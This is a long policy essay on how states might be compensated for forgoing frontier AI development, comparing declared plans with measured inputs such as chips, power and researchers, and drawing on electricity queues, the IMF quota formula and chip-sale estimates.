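# Basing payments for AI restraint on measured compute, chips and researchers instead of declared plans

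## Paying states for AI restraint, and why declared plans are a weak basis

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Only a few companies build them, most of them American or Chinese. Some researchers want governments to agree on limits to this work because they fear that more powerful systems could help terrorists make weapons, upset the balance between nuclear powers or escape human control. Such an agreement would ask some states to stop work they have begun and others never to begin it. Both groups would give something up by signing, and the states that benefit may have to compensate them.

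A restraint payment is money, technology or access that a state receives in return for not developing frontier AI. The state is selling its forgone option, which is the chance to develop frontier AI, whether or not it would ever have taken that chance. Similarly, when a farmer sells the right to build houses on a field, the price depends on what the field could hold, and the buyer rarely asks whether the farmer had plans to build.

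The likely payers are the states with the most AI revenue to share and the most to lose from a race, which for now means the United States and China, or a coalition around one or both. The likely recipients are states that could plausibly enter the field but have not yet got far. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on benefit-sharing as a tool of American policy, distinguishes payments that would draw states into a coalition on safe AI development from payments that would secure the American lead. The second kind ought to cost more, because a state that stops while its payer carries on accepts the payer's dominance, whereas it keeps its place relative to its neighbours if everyone stops. No agreement of either kind seems to exist.

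### Accelerators and the H100-equivalent

Much of what outsiders can measure about a state's ability to build frontier AI is hardware. Developers train a model by using computers to adjust its internal numbers, hundreds of billions of them or more, until its answers improve. This takes a vast amount of arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Ordinary processors are too slow, so developers use accelerators, chips specialised for AI computation such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend line. A frontier training run uses thousands of them together for weeks or months.

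AI chips differ widely in speed, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after an Nvidia chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines one H100e as 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, meaning that each number takes up 16 binary digits. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives 15,824, a score that export-control lawyers call Total Processing Performance. Another chip's value in H100e is its own score divided by 15,824. The unit leaves out memory, which also affects training, but Scher and colleagues judge that memory matters less than raw speed.

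Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP at half their peak 8-bit speed. They would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level above which the draft treaty bans training. Sixteen hundred H100s would get there in a week. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues place near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the same sixteen hundred chips could perform in three weeks. The leading companies' largest runs are much bigger, but the number of accelerators a state can use still determines how large a model it can train in a given time.

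### What published proposals offer

Writers on AI agreements have given more thought to what joining states should get than to how much. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) comes closest in spirit to a restraint payment. It proposes a club of states, with the United States and its allies at its core, whose members would regulate frontier AI at home, keep advanced chips from non-members and share the benefits of AI. The sharing is explicitly meant to compensate states for the burden of the other two duties. The states that stand to gain most from AI would contribute. Recipients, especially in the Global South, could choose among subsidised access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing capacity for running them, support for domestic capacity, and cash.

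O'Keefe gives no figure, admits to being "far from understanding" what an attractive and just scheme would look like, and wants the recipients to take the lead in saying what they would accept. That is politically sensible, but it makes a fair price hard to set because recipients who name their own compensation have an incentive to ask for a lot. The club would also require less than full restraint, since its members would regulate frontier AI but could keep building it.

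Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, sort the possible benefits into three kinds. States could share the ingredients of AI development (computing power, data, skilled people, knowledge of methods), access to finished systems, or the financial proceeds, such as a portion of AI companies' profits or of tax revenue. Most of the reasons they give for sharing concern development and national self-determination, but they also give a strategic one. Rich AI states could tie the benefits to compliance with safety rules and so draw others into an agreement. Of these benefits, a portion of profits is the closest to a sum of money, but it only sets the total to hand out and doesn't determine how much should go to Brazil and how much to France.

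O'Keefe warns that a recipient paid in chips and models could leave the agreement and keep them. The chips would also make it easier for the recipient to end its restraint, so a payer would do better to offer cash, or access that it can cut off.

Scher and colleagues ask for far more than O'Keefe does. Their draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP everywhere, restricts research that would advance AI towards superintelligence, and could last for decades. In return, members may buy and run accelerators under supervision, while sellers must presume that any sale to a non-member is forbidden. Scher and colleagues also mention security and access to AI infrastructure as inducements. Joining would also remove a threat, because the draft lets members sabotage or, as a last resort, attack the hardware of any state that pursues superintelligence. None of its fifteen articles provides for paying states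 for what they forgo. Only the commentary discusses payment for restraint, and only to individuals. It suggests that the American government might seize chips and compensate their owners, and that a government might pay scientists to stay in harmless work, as an international centre did for Soviet nuclear researchers in the 1990s.

Other proposed inducements are similar. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties, adds joint research laboratories and a certification scheme under which certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Exclusion from a large market can push a state to sign, but it doesn't help determine whether, for example, Poland's signature is worth more than Chile's.

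Giving up an option for thirty years is also a larger sacrifice than giving it up for five, but the drafts are vague about how long the restraint would last. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed a set of arms-control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none that states criteria for ending the whole treaty. If nobody can say how long the restraint will last, a yearly payment makes more sense than a lump sum.

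No one seems to have published a formula for how much to pay. Neither O'Keefe nor Scher and colleagues propose one, and the wider discussion has covered only what kinds of benefits to share and why.

### Why a declared plan carries little information

Declared plans are a weak basis for paying states for AI restraint because each state alone supplies the figure that determines its payment. A declared plan is what a state says it would build without the agreement. Basing payments on these plans is the obvious approach because they seem to describe each state's loss directly.

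Suppose a fund pays $1,000 a year for every H100e a state says it would have installed. A state that declares 100,000 collects $100 million a year, and a state that declares a million collects $1 billion. Buying 100,000 H100s would cost about $3 billion at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, but declaring them takes only a speech and a policy paper. Since each extra declared chip brings in another $1,000 at no cost, a self-interested government would keep adding chips until its claim became ridiculous.

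A declared plan is what economists call cheap talk, a message that costs nothing to send and doesn't bind the sender. When every sender profits from the same exaggeration, the listener learns nothing from the message. A government with engineers, land and funding declares a million chips, and so does a government with none of these. The state that reports honestly gets the least. Scaling every claim down doesn't help, because if the fund halves each claim, states will double theirs.

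Exaggerated plans are usually exposed when what was promised never gets built. This check fails when a state is paid for restraint, because its plan describes what it would have built without the agreement. A state that declares a million chips and builds none has kept its promise exactly, even if it never meant to build any, and a later audit can't show whether it did.

Declarations of what a state already has are easier to check than declarations of what it plans, because an inspector can visit a site and count the chips. Scher and colleagues' draft relies heavily on such declarations. It requires each member to provide, within 120 days, a register of every cluster larger than 16 H100e, listing its location and the type and quantity of its chips, and to update the register at least every 90 days. Declared plans are a less weak basis for payment if the state published them before anyone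 had mentioned payment, when inflating them would have earned it nothing. But many governments had only vague AI plans at that stage, so this better evidence is scarce.

### What electricity queues show about cheap declarations

Electricity companies have faced a similar problem. Developers must request a grid connection for a large data centre. In many places the request has cost little compared with the project, and a place in the queue is valuable, so developers file early, ask for more capacity than they need, and sometimes file for the same project in several regions while they look for the best terms.

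ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, keeps a queue of requests from very large users, most of them data centres. The queue grew from roughly 226 gigawatts in late 2025 to a reported 474 gigawatts in August 2026. That is more than five times the highest demand the whole ERCOT grid had ever served by the end of 2025, which was about 85.5 gigawatts.

Some of that demand is real, since the queue covers several years of building and Texas is adding data centres quickly. But in 2025 ERCOT's forecasters cut data-centre requests by roughly half, because the sites already running drew only about half the power their owners had asked for. The queue also overstates future load because some projects are never built.

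Declared demand for data-centre power at AEP Ohio, the utility that serves the Columbus area, fell by more than half once a request committed the applicant to spending money. The utility had requests for more than 30 gigawatts on its books. In July 2025 the state's regulators approved new terms that require large data centres to pay for at least 85 per cent of the capacity they sign up for, whether they use it or not, for up to twelve years. The requests then fell to about 13 gigawatts.

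Some of the missing 17 gigawatts may have been real projects that were no longer profitable under the new terms, or that developers moved to another state. Some of the remaining 13 may never get built. The drop still gives a rough idea of how far a declared number can shrink when whoever declared it has to back it with a commitment.

There is a strong case that states paid for restraint would inflate their plans more than applicants for electricity connections did in Texas and Ohio. Those applicants earned nothing for the size of their requests. They inflated them for the mild advantage of a better place in line, and most expected that they might one day have to use the connection. A state under a restraint agreement would earn more for each unit it claimed and would be certain that nobody could ever require it to build. Reputation and accountability to parliament should hold some governments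 back, but the electricity evidence doesn't show how many.

Ohio's remedy would also work poorly for AI restraint. A data-centre company that pays for 85 per cent of its capacity gets that capacity, but a state that spends money on a facility it has promised not to use for frontier AI gets much less in return. Requiring such spending as proof of sincerity would therefore push states to buy hardware mainly to show the payer.

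### What declarations would catch

Payments based on measured inputs can miss capacity that a state plans to build, which declared plans would include. A state might have a large sovereign wealth fund, cheap energy and a firm decision to build frontier models, but not receive its first shipment of accelerators until next spring. A formula that counts installed chips would pay it nothing, even though it is giving up a great deal under the definition of the forgone option. The same formula would pay something to a state with an ageing cluster and no ambitions.

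A state with money can build computing capacity quickly if someone will sell it the chips. Finke, drawing on data from the research group Epoch AI, notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and that the fastest schedule for a one-gigawatt centre is twelve months. Finke also takes seriously the possibility that a state far behind the leaders could acquire enough chips to catch up. On those timings, an empty site with financing is worth almost as much as a finished one.

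How much a rich state without chips gives up by holding back depends on whether it could buy them. Under a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, exporters would presume that a sale to any non-member is forbidden, and such a state could spend its fund only on smuggling or on a domestic chip industry that takes many years to build. It would be giving up little, though mainly because others had closed the market, and whether late starters deserve compensation for that is a question of fairness as much as measurement. In an open market the same state could be a serious contender within a year, and paying it nothing would give it a reason to stay outside the agreement, or to buy the chips first and sign afterwards.

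A payer can credit such a state without relying on its declared plans, because real projects leave evidence before the chips arrive, such as a budget approved by parliament, a deposit on a chip order, a power contract or foundations at a building site. Each costs money, and an outsider can check it, at least in principle. Nearly all of these are inputs or contracts for inputs, so a payer who requires them has already mostly replaced declared plans with measurement.

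## Formulas that turn measured inputs into a payment

A payer who counts chips and people instead of reading plans still has to turn the counts into dollars. It wants to compensate a state for the option it forgoes, which nobody can count, so it calculates the payment in steps. It first measures the state's observable inputs and combines them into a capacity index, a single number for how much frontier AI work the state could do. From the index it estimates how likely the state is to reach the frontier, and by what date. It then puts a value on reaching the frontier and decides how much of that value to pay.

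Suppose that reaching the frontier would be worth $20 billion a year to a state, that the state has a one in ten chance of getting there, and that the payer agrees to cover half of the expected loss. The payment is then $20 billion × 0.1 × 0.5, or $1 billion a year. No audit could settle whether these estimates of value and chance are right, but the payment should be $500 million if the true chance is one in twenty, and $2 billion if reaching the frontier is worth $40 billion.

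The steps differ greatly in how much evidence supports them. Inspectors can measure the inputs, with some error. The index is arithmetic on those measurements, though somebody has to choose the weights. The chance and date of arrival depend on a model of AI progress, and the race between American and Chinese companies provides some evidence for such a model. There is almost no evidence for the value of arriving. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) modelled a mutual pause between two AI powers, which required figures for how much each power values survival and strategic control. Gan set survival at 1 and control at 4, in arbitrary units, and wrote that no evidence guides either figure.

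Gan's model is still useful for estimating what a payment has to cover. In its main example, each country gets 1.0 if both race and 2.5 if both pause, because pausing lowers the risk of catastrophe and saves the cost of development. A country gets 3.2 if it secretly breaks the pause and its rival doesn't respond in time. To keep a country in the pause, a payer would therefore need to pay only 0.7, the difference between breaking the pause and keeping it, rather than the full 3.2. It could pay less if inspectors have a fair chance of catching a breach. The figures would differ for a small state outside the race, but the cost of building would still reduce the value of the option to build.

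Because the later steps have so little support, a workable formula skips them. It converts the index into a payment with one scale factor, for instance $1 billion a year for the state with the largest index, which the parties set by bargaining. That factor covers all the guesses about chances and prizes. The formula then only has to set the ratio between payments, meaning how much one state should get for each dollar that another gets. This is a smaller task than valuing an option, and measurement can help with it.

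### How much capability compute buys

The ratio is fair only if a larger index means a better chance of reaching the frontier. Most of the evidence comes from comparing the United States with China. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in 2026 that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China, and that this gives American models a lead of about eight months. Increasing the advantage to well over a hundred times would, in its estimate, add "several months". The second tenfold increase therefore seems to add about as much time as the first, or less, so the lead grows slowly relative to computing power.

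The Institute argues for tighter export controls, and its case is stronger if a compute advantage produces a longer lead. But others find a similar lag. Epoch AI puts the average gap between American and Chinese models at seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. In written testimony to a US House of Representatives committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan put it at several months or more. Because the gap has varied this much between the same two countries, an estimate of how far behind a given compute ratio leaves a state could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

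According to The Next Web (2026), reporting on Stanford University's AI Index, private investment in AI is 23 times as high in the United States as in China, yet in March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 39 points on the Arena leaderboard, 1,503 to 1,464. Arena ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Its scores work like chess ratings, so a 39-point gap means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time. But much of what people ask on Arena is ordinary chat, where a weaker model often does well enough, and private investment leaves out what the Chinese state spends. More spending seems to raise capability slowly, and a payer can't use this comparison to estimate how slowly.

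Better algorithms explain part of the weak return. The Institute for Progress reports that the compute needed to train a model of given ability may be falling at least tenfold a year. To see how this affects a payment formula, suppose state A has 100,000 H100e and 500 AI researchers, B has 20,000 and 2,000, and C has 5,000 and 200. *An international project to develop AGI*, a proposal with a draft treaty from the research organisation Forethought, would require permission for any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, A's chips could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in 16 weeks, B's in 80 weeks and C's in a little over six years. But if efficiency improves tenfold in a year, C could wait a year and then train a model of the same ability with 10²⁶ FLOP in 32 weeks, finishing in under two years without buying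 more chips.

These times are too optimistic because they are based on using every chip in the country for one run and leave out the experiments that come before it. C also needs to learn the better algorithms from somebody. Even so, the times show that C's option grows over time while its measured inputs stay the same.

A state can also gain abilities through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The Institute for Progress describes Chinese companies doing this with very little compute of their own. It cites an American industry estimate that stopping them could add about seven months to the American lead, almost as much as the present compute advantage provides, though the companies behind such an estimate have an interest in a high figure. The Institute also notes that distillation works less well when the learning model is much smaller than the model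 it learns from. Compute therefore still matters to a state that copies, and a chip count is still a partly useful measure of what that state could do.

Gan's model separates a follower's own research from diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods. It assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so four times the compute only doubles the pace. In the scenario the model has to match, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. To match it, the model needs 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress to come from diffusion and the follower's own research to run at about 13 per cent of the leader's pace. Both figures follow from the scenario, and nobody has measured them. In a simpler version of the model, moving the starting gap from six months to four raises the share from diffusion to 94 per cent, and moving it to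 eight lowers it to 58 per cent. Giving the follower as much compute as the leader cuts its catch-up time from 12 months to 4.4, a modest gain for so much hardware.

If Gan is roughly right, the value of a state's inputs depends on what the leaders do. When everybody stops, the leaders publish no new methods and release no new models to distil, so a small state has to close the remaining gap with its own chips and staff. An index built from those inputs measures its option fairly well. When the payer carries on, the small state can keep following at a distance with few inputs of its own, so the index will understate its option.

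The option doesn't stay constant even in a full stop. Gan assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months during the pause, and finds that the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. If the payer measured the index only once, at the start, it would not reflect this growth.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, affect both the value of the option and the chance of using it. They trail the frontier by about eight months, according to the Institute for Progress. A state that signs a restraint agreement can still use them, so it gives up only the difference between the frontier and what it can download, plus any strategic benefit of controlling its own model. It gives up more if the agreement also stops leading companies from publishing their models.

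None of this evidence concerns states like A, B and C. The United States and China both have large AI industries, thousands of experienced researchers and enough chips to make the attempt. At smaller scales, a state may be held back more by a lack of researchers than by a lack of chips. C's 5,000 accelerators could have done the arithmetic for DeepSeek-V3's training run in about a week, but few people would expect a state with 200 researchers to have built that model.

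### One example, three formulas

A formula for paying A, B and C must set how far plentiful researchers can make up for scarce chips, and the three obvious formulas differ on this. In the table, K is the number of accelerators in H100e and L is the number of researchers. The scale factor is set so that A receives $1 billion a year when every state's figures are true.

| Formula | A | B | C | C, if it declares 500,000 accelerators |
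|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product: K^0.7 × L^0.3 | $1bn | $491m | $93m | $2.34bn |
| Weighted sum of shares: 0.7 for K, 0.3 for L | $1bn | $543m | $82m | $953m |
| Minimum of K/100 and L | $1bn | $400m | $100m | $400m |

The product is a Cobb–Douglas function. B has a fifth of A's accelerators and four times its researchers, so its index is 0.2^0.7 × 4^0.3, or 0.491 times A's. Doubling a state's accelerators raises its payment by 62 per cent, doubling its researchers raises it by 23 per cent, and doubling both doubles the payment. A state with no accelerators gets no payment, however many researchers it has.

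For the weighted sum, the payer first works out each state's share of each input. A has 80 per cent of the three states' accelerators and 18.5 per cent of their researchers, so its index is 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.185, or 0.616. B's is 0.334. Under this formula researchers can fully replace chips, so even with no accelerators B would still collect about $308 million for every billion that went to A. That might suit a payer who worries about a state with talent and money that hasn't received its chips yet, but it would also send large sums to states that couldn't train anything large.

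Taking the minimum assumes that accelerators and researchers can't replace each other. It treats frontier work as needing 100 accelerators for each researcher and ignores whatever is left over. B's 20,000 accelerators are enough for 200 researchers, so its other 1,800 researchers add nothing to its payment. A could lose half its accelerators and still collect $1 billion. The ratio of 100 is a guess, and payments depend heavily on it. With a ratio of 50, B would get $800 million instead of $400 million, and C would get $200 million.

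The choice of weights can matter even more than the choice of formula. With exponents of 0.5 and 0.5 instead of 0.7 and 0.3, the product formula would give B $894 million and C $141 million. An exponent of 0.5 on compute is plausible, since Gan uses the same figure. Nobody has estimated the right weights for states of this size, and B, which has many researchers, would argue for different weights than A.

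Some evidence favors the product or the minimum over the sum. Chan testified that limited access to compute holds Chinese AI companies back, start-ups most of all, even though China has a large supply of researchers. If researchers could easily replace chips, the shortage would hurt less. I expect the true relationship is between the product and the minimum, but one country under export controls is weak evidence for a general rule.

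The last column of the table shows the payments when a payer applies each formula to a declared plan. C declares that it would have installed 500,000 accelerators, a hundred times what it has. Under the product, its payment rises 25-fold to $2.34 billion, more than twice what A gets for hardware it really owns. Taking the minimum limits C's payment to $400 million because C has only 200 researchers, although it could declare more of those too. With the weighted sum, the three payments always total $1.62 billion, so C's false claim raises its payment to $953 million at the others' expense. A's payment falls to $274 million and B's to $398 million. Both would have a strong reason to challenge C's figures, which is useful if they can find out what C really has.

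In all three formulas, payment also rises much more steeply with size than the evidence on leads would suggest. If each factor of ten in compute is worth eight months, B is less than six months behind A, and C is about ten months behind. Yet under the product formula C gets 9 per cent of what A gets. Whether that is unfair depends on what the payment is for. If the prize goes mainly to whoever arrives first, C may lose nearly all of it by being ten months behind, and 9 per cent could be generous. But a payer that mostly wants to keep dangerous systems from appearing anywhere during a twenty-year agreement gains almost as much from C's restraint as from A's, provided C could build them in that time. For that payer, a formula proportional to size offers C too little to persuade it to sign.

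### Why power should check the chip count

A payer that adds data-centre power to the index as a third input counts the same hardware twice. Accelerators need electricity roughly in proportion to their number, so power and chips mostly measure the same thing. Power is appealing because outsiders can observe it and because an index with three inputs looks harder to manipulate.

Suppose the payer uses the weighted sum but now gives chips a weight of 0.5, power 0.3 and researchers 0.2. If each state's share of power is about the same as its share of chips, hardware's combined weight rises from 0.7 to 0.8. B's payment falls from $543 million to $408 million and C's from $82 million to $69 million, although nothing about either state has changed. Older chips also use more electricity for the same amount of computing, so including power would reward a state for running an inefficient data centre.

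Taking the lower of the two chip estimates protects the payer against false reports better than averaging them. The average of two independent estimates is usually more accurate than either one alone, but only when the errors are honest. Suppose C has 5,000 accelerators and the power to run 5,000, but reports 50,000. Averaging gives it credit for 27,500. Taking the lower estimate gives it credit for 5,000, and inspectors can investigate the large gap between the two. To cheat successfully, C would also have to fake or build the electricity supply.

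Taking the lower estimate would underpay a state that honestly reports chips it keeps in storage, or one whose power connection the payer has underestimated. A sensible rule would tolerate small differences between the estimates and send inspectors to check large ones before anyone cuts a payment.

### The IMF quota formula

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that run short of foreign currency, has used formulas to combine economic measurements into national shares since its founding in 1944. Each member has a quota. The quota governs how much money the member provides to the Fund and how much it can borrow, and it largely determines its votes. The IMF's *Quota Formula Review* (2012), a staff paper, describes the formula that members agreed in 2008:

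Calculated share = (0.5Y + 0.3O + 0.15V + 0.05R)^0.95

Y is the member's share of world GDP, averaged over three years, with GDP weighted 60 per cent at market exchange rates and 40 per cent at rates that adjust for local prices. O is openness, the yearly sum of a country's current payments and receipts (goods, services, income and transfers), averaged over five years. V is variability, or how much current receipts and capital flows have fluctuated around their trend over thirteen years. R is the member's share of official currency reserves. After applying the exponent, staff rescale the results to add up to 100.

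The formula is similar to the weighted sum for A, B and C. In 2008 the members preferred to use shares of world totals rather than amounts in money, and to add the variables rather than multiply them. The averaging periods keep one unusual year, or a swing in the exchange rate, from affecting the result too much.

The exponent of 0.95 is a compression factor, which shrinks large shares and enlarges small ones. A country whose share before compression is 200 times another's ends up with about 153 times as much. Applied to the weighted sum in the example, the same exponent would raise B's payment from $543 million to about $560 million and C's from $82 million to about $92 million. Members introduced it because most of the variables rise with the size of an economy, so adding them together favours large countries. Across all members, the correlation between market GDP and openness was 0.92,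 and between openness and variability 0.96, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Counting both chips and power creates the same problem. As a compromise, the Fund kept the overlapping variables and corrected the result slightly afterwards, and members agreed to review this after 20 years. A new AI formula could leave out overlapping variables.

Much of the dispute has been over openness, because it counts gross flows. When a port imports goods worth $100 million and ships them on for $101 million, its openness rises by $201 million, although it has added only $1 million of value. Some members have long wanted openness to count only the value a country adds. Staff agreed that this would avoid double counting, but found in 2012 that the data didn't allow it. An earlier IMF paper on quota calculations contains a table of adjustments for re-exports, but the Fund gave up such selective adjustments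 with the 2008 formula.

Statistical conventions can change the figures too. Annexes to the IMF's *Quota Formula* paper of 2013 explain that when a country processes goods that belong to someone else, newer accounting rules record only the fee, while the older rules counted the full value of the goods entering and leaving. This significantly changed some countries' measured openness, although their factories were doing the same work.

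Accelerators pose the same difficulty, because a country that assembles servers and ships them on would look like a major AI power if the payer counted gross imports. The Fund's staff also doubted whether a financial centre should get credit for foreigners' money that passes through it, and the same doubt applies to data centres that serve foreign customers. The Institute for Progress cites a White House claim that the Chinese company Moonshot AI used cloud services to train its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. If that is true, a formula that counts chips by location would pay Thailand for China's capacity.

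Every choice of variable helps some members at the expense of others. Fund staff recalculated the shares without openness and found that the American share would rise by 3.3 percentage points, while the Netherlands would lose 0.7 of its 2.1 points, Belgium 0.6 of its 1.4, and Singapore 0.6 of its 1.2. Those three trading countries therefore had good reason to defend the variable. Part of its official justification was that open economies might need to borrow more from the Fund. Staff tested this against twenty years of lending and found almost no correlation between the effect of openness on a country's share and its use of the Fund's money. Openness kept its weight of 0.3, partly because it had other justifications, such as a country's stake in global stability. An AI formula could easily keep inputs in the same way, because some recipients gain from them.

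The IMF's formula guides decisions on quotas but does not bind them. In the 2010 round, members used it to distribute 60 per cent of the increase, and it played only a supporting role in the rest. In December 2023 they agreed to raise every quota by 50 per cent without using the formula. According to Bretton Woods Project's *Spring Meetings 2026 wrap up* (2026), as of April 2026 the American Congress had still not approved the money for that increase.

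Boston University (2025) notes that a new IMF quota formula needs 85 per cent of the voting power, so the United States, with more than 15 per cent, can block any change. *The IMF's 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula to Deliver on Development*, also from Boston University, treats a reform as politically feasible only if the United States and the euro area keep their vetoes and China doesn't gain one, and concludes that the current formula is a poor guide on those terms. In the 2012 calculations, China's calculated quota share was 8.6 per cent, against an agreed share of 6.4 per cent. The IMF reported in 2026 that members disagree about whether the 2008 formula still meets its own principles but have agreed to develop a new one.

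That record suggests that a formula may not take the politics out of restraint payments, but the disputes are much more about the variables and weights than about the measurements. This is partly because the Fund uses statistics that governments already collect for their own purposes. It added GDP adjusted for local prices only in 2008, after an international price survey had covered 146 countries. No comparable official statistics exist for accelerators, so an AI fund would have to compile them before it could apply its formula.

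An AI fund should also avoid tying votes to its capacity index. IMF quotas determine what members contribute, how much they can borrow and how many votes they have, so any technical adjustment also changes who governs the Fund. If the capacity index decided only a yearly payment, losing a few points would only cost a state some money.

### Shares in a common project

A payer could also avoid measuring capacity by giving restrained states fixed shares of what frontier AI earns. Under Forethought's proposal, a group of democracies led by the United States would develop AI together, on the model of Intelsat, the international organisation that once ran the world's communications satellites. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other founding members would hold 15 per cent together. Later investors, including companies, could buy 23 per cent. The remaining 10 per cent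 would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that verifiably hadn't tried to train models above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission and hadn't attacked members. Half of that 10 per cent would be split equally between countries and half by population.

These countries would also get access to the project's released models, the right to trade in AI products, and a commitment that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other countries would lose all AI-related trade. The equity shares most resemble a restraint payment. If the project earned $100 billion a year and 180 countries with 7.4 billion people qualified, each country would get about $28 million plus roughly 68 cents per inhabitant. Brazil, with about 212 million people, would collect about $171 million, and France, with about 68 million, about $74 million. Yet France is home to Mistral, a developer of large models,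 and probably has the better chance of reaching the frontier. Population and statehood are almost useless for estimating what a country gives up by holding back. A capacity index, despite its faults, would rank France above Brazil if France had more accelerators and researchers.

The founders' shares aren't based on measurement either. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the website version of the proposal, justifies the American majority on grounds of feasibility, since the United States already dominates AI and would otherwise most likely develop the technology alone. This is a judgement about bargaining power, and the essay's author expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

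One clear advantage of equity over the formulas for A, B and C is that nobody needs to guess in advance what frontier AI is worth. Equity replaces that assumed value, the weakest link in the calculation, with a figure from the project's accounts. The restrained states get a share of whatever the technology earns, whether that is trillions or very little. But this works only if somebody goes on developing frontier AI and earning money from it. Under a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, where everybody stops, the fund would have only the profits of existing systems to share, and the restrained states would need another source of payment.

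Equity is also much harder to inflate, because importing chips doesn't increase a country's population, and splitting a country in two to collect the equal share twice would cost more than it brings in. A state that wants a larger share can buy some of the 23 per cent on sale, which funds the project's work instead of chips the state doesn't need.

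## Counting accelerators: stocks, imports and who controls them

An index based on hardware needs a count of accelerators, which even the host country's government may not have. Malaysia hosts data centres with several hundred thousand H100 equivalents. On 1 December 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," and said he had asked the United States for a list of buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

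Outsiders estimate national chip stocks from chip makers' accounts, customs records, analysts' reports on Chinese factories and court cases about smuggling. They have concentrated on China because American export controls made the size of its stock a political question. China is an awkward test case for restraint payments because its companies have had reasons to hide chips, while a state under a payment formula would want to show as many as it could. But few countries have been studied as much, so the Chinese estimates give the best idea of how large the errors are.

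### From revenue to chips

Nvidia, the largest seller of accelerators, publishes its revenue every quarter but rarely the number of chips it sold. Epoch AI estimates that number by splitting Nvidia's revenue from computing hardware between chip models, with the help of executives' remarks to investors, and dividing each part by an estimated price. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, this revenue was $102.3 billion. Nvidia would have sold 4.1 million chips at an average price of $25,000, or 3.4 million at $30,000.

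Published prices for an H100 run from about $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some include a share of the cost of the server that holds the chips.

In late 2025, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave sales figures that outsiders could use to check the method. He said Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million newer Blackwell chips, excluding China. Epoch's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The errors nearly cancel in the total number of chips, but a Blackwell chip does roughly two and a half times as much arithmetic as an H100, so the model's total in H100e is about 7 per cent too low, an error a payer could tolerate.

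Other makers disclose less. Google designs its own TPUs and buys them through Broadcom, so Epoch estimates what Google paid Broadcom and divides it by a modelled price per chip (cost plus Broadcom's margin). Amazon has disclosed some volumes. For Huawei, Epoch combines outside analysts' estimates, and for Cambricon, a smaller Chinese maker, it starts from the company's annual report, which gives one sales figure for all products. A large error in the Huawei estimate would hardly change the world total, since Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the company's 2026 output at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's in computing power. But it would change China's total a lot, because Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of computing power, at least by the chips' rated speed.

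Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* covers Nvidia from 2022, Google from 2023 and the rest from 2024. Leaving out earlier sales makes estimates of the world's stock only slightly less accurate, because sales have grown so fast that older chips are a small part of it. The loss of accuracy would be much greater for a small country whose main cluster dates from 2020.

A state can't easily inflate an estimate based on an American company's audited accounts without buying the chips. Inflating the count is easier for a state with its own chip maker, which could report defective chips as output or sell chips to the state to sit unused in a warehouse. Nobody outside the country would have records to check these figures against.

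### Who owns the chips

Sales figures don't show who has the chips now. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* dataset, launched in April 2026, divides the sales among owners using sellers' disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Excluding smuggled chips, Chinese companies held just over 5 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

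This dataset has an obvious gap for restraint payments because Epoch names the largest technology companies and groups Chinese buyers together, but puts a significant minority of chips under "Other", where a Polish or Chilean company's chips would appear. It also assigns chips by company rather than by data centre location, so an American company's cluster in Finland counts as American. Epoch counts chips when the seller books the revenue, so a counted chip may still be at a server assembler, weeks or months from being used.

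Ownership is also easier to change than it looks. Some data centres belong to joint ventures with outside investors, and Epoch attributes these without the strict legal criteria a payer would need. Suppose an American company runs 50,000 H100e in a country whose sovereign wealth fund buys the chips and leases them back to the company for five years. The country's holdings would rise by 50,000 H100e, and the fund would earn rent while it waited for the payment, although the same engineers would still be running the same work on the chips.

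### Customs records

In October 2026 Epoch released an imports explorer, which uses customs records and estimates of domestic production to work out where chips have gone. Since 2022, about 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter that reports Epoch's data, puts China's share at 18 per cent by number of chips. A formula that counted chips without adjusting for their computing power would nearly double China's share.

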